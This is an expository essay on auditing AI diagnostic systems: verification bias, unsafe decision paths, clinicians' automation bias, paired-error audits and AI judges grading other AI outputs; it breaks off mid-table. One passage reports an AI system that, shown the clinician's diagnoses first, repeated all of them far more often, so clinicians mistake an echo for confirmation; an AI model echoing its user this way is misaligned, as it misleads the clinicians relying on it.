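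Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 AI systems two ways to decline. One was for cases that more data could resolve, and the other was for cases that remain medically ambiguous even with a complete record and need an expert's interpretation. All 16 systems were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have declined than to decline when a definite answer was available.

### Outcomes that treatment changes

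Follow-up can fail to show whether a diagnosis was right because doctors act on diagnoses, although checking whether the patient gets worse seems to avoid arguments between experts. If an AI system diagnoses a bacterial infection, the doctor prescribes antibiotics and the patient recovers, the system may have been right, or the patient may have had a virus and recovered without help.

The problem is worse when the AI system predicts what will happen *without* treatment. Suppose it flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate unless they have an operation, and 60 of them would. Surgeons operate on 80 of the 100 and choose well, so those 80 include 56 of the 60. Only 4 of the other 20 patients deteriorate. An auditor who follows up those 20 will find a rate of 20% and may conclude that the system overestimates the risk, although 60% of the whole group would have deteriorated without surgery.

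This resembles verification bias, except that a biopsy could have revealed the answer for a patient who missed one, while no test can reveal how a patient who had surgery would have fared without it. Auditors can estimate that outcome by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones, but only if the records contain everything that influenced the surgeons' choice and some patients of every kind went without surgery. If surgeons always operate on the most severe cases, there are no similar untreated patients to compare them with. When doctors are unsure whether surgery helps, a trial can assign it at random, so auditors no longer need to know what influenced the surgeons' choice.

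An alternative is to check a narrower claim, such as whether the appendix was inflamed. An operation can confirm that diagnosis, but only for patients who had the operation, and it can't show what would have happened if the surgeon had waited. Similarly, a biopsy may confirm that a patient has cancer, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A system that finds many of these cancers will score very well even though it helps its patients little.

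Readers can correct for some of these problems if a study reports enough detail. STARD is a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, and STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends it to AI systems. The general checklist covers what the reference standard was and why the researchers chose it, whether the people applying it knew the test's result, and how the researchers handled missing or indeterminate answers. It also asks for the number of patients at each stage, a table comparing test results with the reference standard, and any treatment given between the test and the reference standard. STARD-AI adds items about the data, the AI system and its fairness across groups. Both checklists cover only reporting, so a study that biopsied only a tenth of its unflagged patients could follow them fully, but its readers would have the numbers to correct its sensitivity from 98% to 80%.

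### Right diagnosis, wrong path

A correct diagnosis at discharge is only weak evidence that a system's earlier advice was sound. The system might name the right heart condition on the fifth day, after recommending on the second day that the patient go home.

An actuarial check deliberately ignores how a source reached its answer, so a follower of Meehl might ask why the path matters. One reason concerns outcomes. A hospital stay involves many decisions, each with its own consequences, and a score for the last one leaves out the rest. The other is a reason to doubt that a good record will continue, since a shortcut that worked on past cases may fail on new ones.

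Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, audit the reasoning by checking whether a system has met the obligations that come with proposing a disease. A system that suggests a blood clot in the lung, for example, should look at the relevant imaging, assess how dangerous the clot is and consider other causes of breathlessness. From 2,563 guidelines and reference documents on respiratory disease, they built a profile for each disease, listing the evidence it needs, the conditions that resemble it and the tests that tell them apart. Physicians reviewed the profiles. For each disease an AI system names, the software finds the matching profile and marks every obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If nobody has done a test yet, the software marks the obligation as unresolved instead of treating the missing result as negative.

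Cao and Chen applied this to 188 difficult cases, releasing the evidence in three stages. Leading models did well when they had all the information at the start but struggled when it came in stages. Cao and Chen conclude that many wrong diagnoses follow from obligations the system neglected earlier. Satisfying every obligation shows that the system's written reasoning covered the items in the profile. The diagnosis may still be wrong, and the profile may lack the item that mattered for the patient.

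AI systems often reach correct answers through shortcuts. In the test by Chatrath and colleagues, the 16 systems answered 65.3% to 76.1% of cases correctly. When the researchers counted only correct answers that avoided a list of prohibited shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the ranking of the systems changed. For the worst-affected system, about one in five correct answers involved a prohibited shortcut.

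Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audit the decisions themselves in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They took 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American hospital database and 108 published case descriptions, and replayed each case in order. At every checkpoint, an AI system received only the evidence available by then, without the doctors' opinions, and recommended tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. Raters scored each decision for potential harm from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), counting omissions as well as actions. They knew the patient's final diagnosis but had to judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it. The study classed decisions scored 2 or 3 as potentially unsafe.

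An AI judge scored all 1,289 replays. Clinicians then scored 300 of them. Replays in which the judge had found problems were more likely to be chosen, so the researchers used inverse weighting to estimate rates for the whole set. Three annotators rated each decision. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements and reviewed a random 10% of the remaining decisions.

| Source of cases | Correct final diagnoses that followed a potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval |
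|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
| American database | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| Published cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

"Correct" here means that the physicians found the final diagnosis acceptable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 91.6% of the Chinese hospital cases, but in 35.2% of those it made an unsafe decision before reaching the diagnosis, so it was both correct and safe in about 59% of all the cases. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent.

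In these percentages, a whole stay counts as unsafe if it includes a single unsafe decision, so longer stays are more likely to be counted. If a quarter of decisions are unsafe and errors are independent, 68% of stays with four decisions will include at least one unsafe decision. This may partly explain why the short published cases did best. No patient was harmed, because the systems only made recommendations about past cases. To tell whether the rates are worse than in ordinary care, raters would need to score doctors' decisions on the same cases in the same way.

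The standard is also shaky, because ten annotators in a pilot agreed little (κ = 0.16) on whether each of 50 errors carried moderate or severe potential harm. An audit that relied on the AI judge alone would have reported 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The finding that correct diagnoses often follow questionable decisions seems secure, because it appears in all three sources and the lowest interval starts at 25.8%, but the exact rates depend on the threshold a particular group of clinicians used.

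Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when someone objects to a bad decision. They stopped 150 replays at the first error and restarted each one with different feedback. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected and that it should reconsider fixed the error in 24.8% of cases. Explaining the problem, the right action and the clinical reason fixed it in 73.6%. But within the next two checkpoints, a new, unrelated safety problem appeared after 30.2% of the explanations, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. This may be partly because the systems kept relying on the correction after new test results had made it outdated.

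## Clinicians as checkers of AI diagnoses

The people who objected to bad decisions in those 150 replays already knew the decisions were bad, but a clinician in a hospital has to notice the problem first. Most plans for AI in medicine depend on clinicians noticing errors, because the system only suggests a diagnosis and a clinician reviews and signs it. As a test of the system's output, the clinician will, like any other test, miss some errors and reject some correct answers.

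### Adoption and resistance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. To measure it, researchers need to know what the clinician would have answered without the advice. They can then calculate two rates:

- The *adoption rate* covers cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI system was right. It is the share in which the clinician switches to the system's answer.
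- The *resistance rate* covers cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI system was wrong. It is the share in which the clinician keeps the right answer.

A study has to report both the adoption rate and the resistance rate, because a clinician can get a perfect score on either one without checking anything. A clinician who accepts everything has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who ignores the system has the reverse.

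In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often physicians adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice from CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians adopted right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%).

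The published counts also make it possible to separate the decisions by whether CORA was right:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Their average accuracy still rose because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If a worse system had given them 48 chances to gain a right answer instead of 171, and 171 chances to lose one instead of 48, then at the same rates of gain and loss they would have gained about 31 right answers and lost about 61.

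A physician who accepted every answer from CORA without reading the question would have scored 87.5%, better than the physicians did. A rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence that physicians are checking the answers. Some of the rise may not be due to CORA's answers, because every physician saw each question again with relevant passages on the screen, and no comparison group got the passages alone.

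Clinicians can also adopt too little of an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

### When the advice is wrong

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of less experienced readers fell further, to about 20% to 25%, so experience protected only partly against wrong suggestions.

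Training in the use of AI might protect clinicians better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

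| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

If the scores cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice the overall loss. Physicians remained vulnerable to the errors after 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

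Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which overstates automation bias. Physicians who get wrong advice miss the help that right advice would have given, and they may also abandon an answer they would otherwise have reached. Only the second effect is automation bias. In the CORA study, physicians were right in 90% of decisions with right advice and 34% with wrong advice, a gap of 56 points, but their own accuracy fell by only 18 points when the advice was wrong. The rest of the gap arose because right advice helped them and because the questions CORA got wrong were harder for physicians too. The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't.

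### Citations and explanations

Developers often add citations or explanations so that clinicians can check an answer instead of trusting it. The physicians in the CORA study behaved very differently depending on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
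| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA's answer came with a citation that appeared to support it, physicians switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one in 77% of cases, and gave up a right answer in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong. They were therefore not much more likely to follow good advice than bad. Without such a citation, they seldom switched at all, which partly explains why their resistance rate looks so good.

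Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so their results do not establish that citations cause physicians to accept wrong answers. The physicians rated the citations themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and a physician who already found a wrong answer convincing may have rated the passage as supportive for that reason. The samples are also small. The resistance rate of 35% has a 95% interval of 17% to 53%, and the rate of 92% has an interval of 79% to 100%. To test for a causal effect, Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or merely concern the same topic.

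Deferring to CORA when a citation seemed supportive was reasonable. Among the 144 such cases in which only one of the physician and CORA was right, CORA was right in 121. Even when no citation seemed supportive, it was right in 50 of 75. The physicians would have been right more often if they had always deferred, but then nobody would have caught any of CORA's errors. Meehl raised this problem about overriding a formula.

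Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did assign explanations at random. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, with no AI support or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4's top diagnosis right | Radiologists who gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
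| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI support. But the table shows that they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw almost no explanation, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in each format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where it was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

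In an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system, with or without explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. So far, then, explanations have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong answers.

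### Trials that found little harm

The best evidence for AI assistance comes from trials that measure results for patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with the same specificity and no increase in cancers found between screening rounds. A trial like this tests the whole arrangement of radiologists and software, so a screening programme can rely on the result without knowing how well the radiologists resist wrong advice. But the result applies only to that arrangement, and a new model or a different rule for sharing the work could change it.

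*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) studied AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Nine general cardiologists assessed the records of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two of them assessed each patient's records, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists who did not know which assessments had been made with AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

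The cardiologists also caught some of AMIE's hallucinations, reporting one that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the imaging report, and corrected itself when the cardiologist questioned it. This is encouraging, but the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations that a cardiologist noticed, so it does not show what share they caught. To measure that, someone else would have to find all the errors independently, or the researchers would have to plant errors and count how many the cardiologists found.

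Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't, and it performed no better than chance. They take this as evidence against direct copying, and it may be, but the result would be the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and might be the same if they had copied it only in the few cases where it was wrong.

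*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest estimate of harm. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 lung cases twice, once with suggestions from the AI model PulmoFoundation and once without, at least four weeks apart. Across the 5,264 pairs of diagnoses, accuracy was 91.7% with the model and 83.2% without it. The pathologist was right without the model but wrong with it in only 32 pairs (0.6%).

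That figure is low mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In 93 of those 120 (77.5%), the pathologist's diagnosis matched the model's wrong suggestion. For 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the suggestion may have changed nothing. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without it.

Those 12 are 10% of the wrong suggestions. If the model were wrong in 20% of cases and pathologists behaved the same way, about 2% of all diagnoses would go from right to wrong after a wrong suggestion, compared with 0.23% in the trial. The model could plausibly be that inaccurate on a harder task. When it predicted from the main tumour whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, it wrongly flagged 95 of 300 patients without spread.

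Measuring how often clinicians catch wrong advice takes many cases when a model is this accurate. Estimating the catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 wrong suggestions, which requires more than 4,000 cases at an error rate of 2.3%. Researchers can save time by planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did. But clinicians may check more carefully in an experiment where half of the suggestions are wrong than in a clinic where one in 40 is, so the experiment may overestimate the catch rate in clinics.

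### Errors that both readers make

A clinician reviewing an AI system's diagnoses can catch an error only in a case the clinician gets right. Suppose the clinician and the AI system each misdiagnose 10 of 100 patients. If they make the same wrong diagnosis in the same 10 patients, they never disagree and the review catches no errors. If they misdiagnose different patients, they disagree on 20 cases, and those 20 cases include every error.

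Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap in a *paired-error audit* before they adopt a system. Clinicians record a diagnosis without AI help, a fixed version of the model gets the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
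|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong in 1.5% of cases, 2.1 times that rate. The 95% interval for the shared error rate is 0.9% to 2.5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

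Clinicians catch fewer of a model's errors when they tend to make the same ones. Even with a resistance rate of 100%, they would catch only 60 of this model's 75 errors, compared with about 68 if the errors were independent. The model is still useful. If a second clinician correctly settled every case in which only the first clinician or the model was right, the error rate would fall from 9.5% for the first clinician alone to 1.5%.

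This kind of overlap can arise without either reader influencing the other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases are hard, and clinicians get 50% of them wrong and the model 30%. Each gets 5% of the other 900 wrong. Even if their errors are independent among the hard cases and among the easy ones, both will be wrong in about 15 hard cases and 2 easy ones, or 1.7% overall. Knight and Leveson (1986), whom Amoei and colleagues cite, found the same problem in software. They ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

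The example is hypothetical, but the PulmoFoundation trial suggests that real overlaps in error can be larger. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in 16.8% of all cases. If their errors had been independent of the model's, they would have been wrong in about 20 of the 120 readings of cases the model got wrong. They were wrong in at least 81, about four times as many. This estimate is rough because the 120 readings come from only 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. Still, it suggests that the pathologists were more likely to err on the cases the model got wrong, where a check was most needed.

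Physicians may nevertheless be better checkers than another AI system. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from those of other language models.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if the shared error rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. If the confidence interval includes that threshold, they say the hospital should check more cases or restrict the tool's use. In their example, the threshold is 0.86%. For the whole interval to fall below it, a 1,000-case audit could find at most two shared errors, but independent readers would be expected to share seven. They calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits, and few hospitals could check 20,000 diagnoses.

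The ratio can also favour a worse tool. A model that was wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the clinicians, would share errors with them in 1.9% of cases. Its ratio would be the ideal 1.0, but it would leave more shared errors than the model in the example and create more disagreements to settle. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by also requiring adequate accuracy. It would be simpler to limit the shared error rate itself, with a stricter limit for dangerous conditions. Hospitals should also count separately the cases in which the clinician and the model gave the same wrong diagnosis, because two different wrong diagnoses produce a disagreement that somebody might investigate.

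### Recording the clinician's view first

The audit and the adoption and resistance rates all require a diagnosis that the clinician reached before seeing the system's. Once a clinician has seen a suggestion, nobody can tell from the final diagnosis whether they agreed with it independently or deferred to it. Amoei and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians record their own judgment first in every case.

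The AI system must not see the clinician's list of diagnoses before it answers. Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which an AI system gave either the first opinion or the second. Amoei and colleagues report a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial. When the system answered second, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The sample is small and the analysis was not planned in advance, but the difference is large. A clinician may take the second opinion as confirmation when the system has only repeated the clinician's own list.

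In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report that both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, although they did not show that either was better than the AI system alone. Contaminated opinions can therefore still be useful to clinicians, but they cannot count as two independent opinions.

Clinicians who record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can still abandon it. The physicians in the CORA study recorded an answer to every question before they saw CORA's, yet they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA's answer was wrong but a citation seemed to support it. The record does let a reviewer see that a clinician changed diagnosis after the system's advice, and ask why. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement to a second clinician who has seen neither answer, instead of accepting either one by default.

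The pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial took a median of 76 seconds per case with the model and 95 seconds without it. Much of that saving would probably disappear if they had to reach a diagnosis before seeing the model's suggestion. A hospital could ask for a prior diagnosis only in a random sample of cases, which would be enough to estimate the rates but would leave no record of a prior diagnosis for most patients.

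The hospital would also have to repeat the measurement, because both clinicians and models change. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI use may have caused the decline. If AI use was the cause, clinicians may become worse at checking a system the longer they work with it.

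### What a signature certifies

A clinician's signature on an AI diagnosis establishes that an identifiable person accepted responsibility for it, which matters if something goes wrong. The signature is evidence for the diagnosis only to the extent that clinicians are more likely to sign a correct suggestion than an incorrect one.

The PulmoFoundation trial allows a rough calculation of how much a pathologist's check changes the chance of error. The model's suggestions were right 97.7% of the time. The pathologists' diagnoses agreed with roughly 4,790 right suggestions and 93 wrong ones, so their endorsement reduced the chance of an error only from 2.3% to about 1.9%. They rejected about 350 right suggestions and 27 wrong ones, so a rejected suggestion was still right about 93% of the time. A rejection roughly tripled the chance that the model was wrong, which justifies asking for another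 opinion but not assuming that the pathologist is right.

These figures apply to eight pathologists, one model and a particular mix of cases. A hospital that measured its own reviewers could report similar figures for its signed diagnoses, but would have to measure again after a model update. Without such figures, a signature cannot show whether the clinician examined the evidence or simply agreed with the model.

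For an individual patient, a record of what the clinician checked is more useful than a signature under the whole assessment, which does not show which claims anyone checked. When a cardiologist questioned AMIE about an abnormality in the heart muscle, the imaging report settled whether that finding was in the record. Another doctor can verify a specific note such as "I read the imaging report, and it does not mention this abnormality."

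## AI systems as checkers of other AI systems

A clinician can check one finding against an imaging report, but nobody can do that for a million notes a week, so developers use a second AI system, called an AI judge, to do the checking. The judge receives the case, the first system's output, the source material for that output and written criteria, and returns a grade, which may be a pass or fail, a score, or a ranking of several drafts. For a clinical note, the source is usually a transcript of the visit, and one criterion might be that the note keeps any instruction about when to seek emergency care. According to *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge graded clinical summaries in 22 seconds on average, compared with 600 seconds for human experts, and its scores were about as consistent with the experts' scores as those were with one another.

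The judge produces its grade in much the same way as the first system produced the note, so somebody has to check the grade too.

### Fixed rules and interpretation

Ordinary software can do some checks without a judge, such as adding up the doses in a prescription and comparing the total with a limit, or comparing the side of the body named in a draft with the side in the radiologist's report. Fixed rules like these give the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect them. But if the report places a collapsed lung on the right and a letter from another hospital places it on the left, a judge has to decide which to believe.

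*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check in a simulated radiology department. Six AI agents (language models that can act through software tools) read invented records and wrote documents such as a summary of who had been told about a finding. Most of the 48 scenarios also had a version with a plausible but misleading statement, such as the letter that names the wrong lung. Before an agent could save anything, eleven fixed rules checked, for example, whether a cited report was current and whether the records documented a claimed conversation. In a further set of runs, a language model also looked for overstated certainty, contradictions and omissions.

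| Checks before saving | Attempts with a serious error | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | −2.8 points (−6.1 to 0.5) |
| Fixed rules and AI checker | 13.2% | −6.2 points (−9.5 to −3.0) |

In one run, an agent was documenting a scan that showed a blood clot in the lung, and it listed a finding from the previous day's X-ray as already communicated. A reader could have concluded that somebody had reported the clot. A fixed rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to a different examination. The rules could not detect an incorrect statement that had a valid source.

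The AI checker caught some of those, but it also raised the number of blocked actions from 196 to 595, and only 32% of the 595 would have broken the reference standard. The roughly 400 extra blocks reduced the number of attempts with a serious error by about 19. Replacing the checker with a larger model did not reduce errors further in the two agents Eminovic and colleagues tried. They suggest that the remaining errors came from misleading content that looked well supported, which would mislead a large model as easily as a small one. The agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of attempts, whether or not they then made a serious error.

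### Comparing a judge with clinicians

To validate a judge, researchers have several clinicians grade the same outputs by the same criteria, without seeing the judge's grades or one another's. The researchers settle disagreements by a method chosen in advance and then compare the judge's grades with the clinicians' final grades. But Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used judges involved no validation by human experts.

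The usual summary is the percentage of cases on which judge and clinicians agree. In the example of 100 notes from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge with 90% agreement catches either 90% of the unsafe notes or none of them, depending on how many there are. The full counts also show what a pass is worth:

| | 50 notes unsafe | 5 notes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, judge flags | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe, judge passes | 5 | 5 |
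| Safe, judge flags | 5 | 5 |
| Safe, judge passes | 45 | 90 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 0% |
| Unsafe share of passed notes | 10% | 5.3% |

When half the notes are unsafe, a pass lowers the chance that a note is unsafe from 50% to 10%. When 5% are unsafe, a pass raises that chance slightly, to 5.3%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, distinguishes the two cases, with a value of 0.80 in the first and −0.05 in the second.

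Abou Mrad and colleagues also compare two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. One misses all five unsafe notes, and the other catches all five but raises five false alarms. Most hospitals would want the second judge, but five unsafe notes are too few to show that it is reliable. A judge that catches only 55% of unsafe notes in the long run would have a 5% chance of catching all five.

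Readers also need to know which class counts as positive in a study. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compares an LLM judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between Mayo Clinic patients and an AI system that answered questions about their procedures. It reports a sensitivity of 94.6% and a specificity of 90.2% for judging whether a response was correct. Judging by the published figures, about 72% of the exchanges were in the positive class, so "positive" presumably meant a correct response. If so, the specificity is the figure that matters for safety, and the judge passed about one in ten of the incorrect responses, which is still a good result.

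Other judges have done far worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's medicine. The judges agreed with physicians when both rated safety on a scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. They may have ranked the answers roughly correctly but set the threshold for passing much too low. If 5% of answers are unsafe, and a judge passes 89% of those and every safe one, then 4.5% of the answers it passes are unsafe, so its approval adds almost no evidence that an answer is safe.

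Validating an AI judge on one criterion or one system doesn't validate it on others. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* reports that, for chatbots serving patients with rheumatic disease, a judge's agreement with physicians was substantial on safety and correctness but weak on whether answers followed the guidelines. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers varied with which source had generated the answer. A hospital that validates a judge on one vendor's notes should therefore repeat the validation before using it on another's.

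### Facts missing from a note

An LLM judge can check a statement in a consultation note by looking for support in the transcript, but when the note omits something, there is no statement to check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this difference by planting errors in notes. They listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and corrected a note until it matched the list. They then made copies with one fact removed, added or altered. The evaluation used 495 pairs of notes, 293 of them with a fact removed.

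The eight judge designs combined two instructions (check only that the transcript supports the note, or also check that the note omits nothing important), two answer formats (yes/no or a score), and either one call to the model or eight. Each design's result is the share of comparisons in which it scored the flawed copy below the intact note, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when facts had been added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when facts had been removed.

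A working judge sees only one version of each note, which makes the task harder:

| Method | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was intact |
|---|---|---|
| Score from eight calls, told to check completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes/no from one call, told to check completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts, then check each one, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

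Telling the judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. Performance improved when the procedure replaced the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of closed ones, such as whether the note mentions the aspirin allergy. The better method still missed almost two-thirds of the flawed notes, and both methods failed when the removed fact was repeated elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues chose the flagging rules for these two methods after seeing the data, so the figures may be a little optimistic.

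The near-chance results come from one family of models, run without extra reasoning before the answer. A judge from a second family, whose reasoning could not be turned off, flagged about 20% of notes with a missing fact and 1% to 4% of intact ones. It was still much better at detecting additions and alterations. Fox works for Composo, which has its own judge in production, but the study reports a poor score for that judge on removed facts (0.52).

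Human reviewers miss omissions too. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, but caught omissions about as often as other errors. A clinician who reads a sample of notes may therefore find omissions that an AI judge seldom reports.

### A count that depends on the instruction

The same four researchers also used AI systems to count errors made by commercial AI scribes, which are programs that write notes from a conversation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three scribes and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched each note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important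 enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 findings, which occurred in 31.3% of the notes.

A physician on the research team then reviewed 30 candidates without knowing which the panel had confirmed. Of 21 randomly chosen confirmed findings, the physician upheld 20 (95.2%, interval 77.3% to 99.2%). A clinician from outside the study upheld all 12 findings in another random sample.

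The 95.2% is a positive predictive value, and it applies only to the 618 confirmed findings, not to the 13,678 proposals. It would be the same if the process had missed ten times as many of the scribes' errors. The process could miss an error because no search proposed it, Claude Opus 5 rated it unimportant, or the panel refuted it. To estimate how many errors it missed, clinicians would have to read a random sample of notes from scratch.

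The samples suggest that the panel refuted many real errors. The panel had rated the physician's other nine candidates highly important but refuted them, and the physician considered all nine genuine. The outside clinician said the same of four more. In total, the panel refuted 1,697 candidates that it had rated highly important. If the nine were a random sample of these, we could be 95% confident that at least 72% were genuine, or about 1,200 candidates, nearly twice the number the panel confirmed.

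But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that people asked to check flags may tend to accept them. Mixing in invented errors would have tested this. A careful reader would have to reject an invented error, whereas the refuted candidates could be real errors that fell short of the panel's strict standard.

That standard came from one instruction, which told the models to refute a candidate if there was any defensible way to do so. Fox and colleagues gave 1,295 of the candidates, from 115 notes, to Claude Opus 5 again with the same evidence and settings, but told it to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor.

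| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
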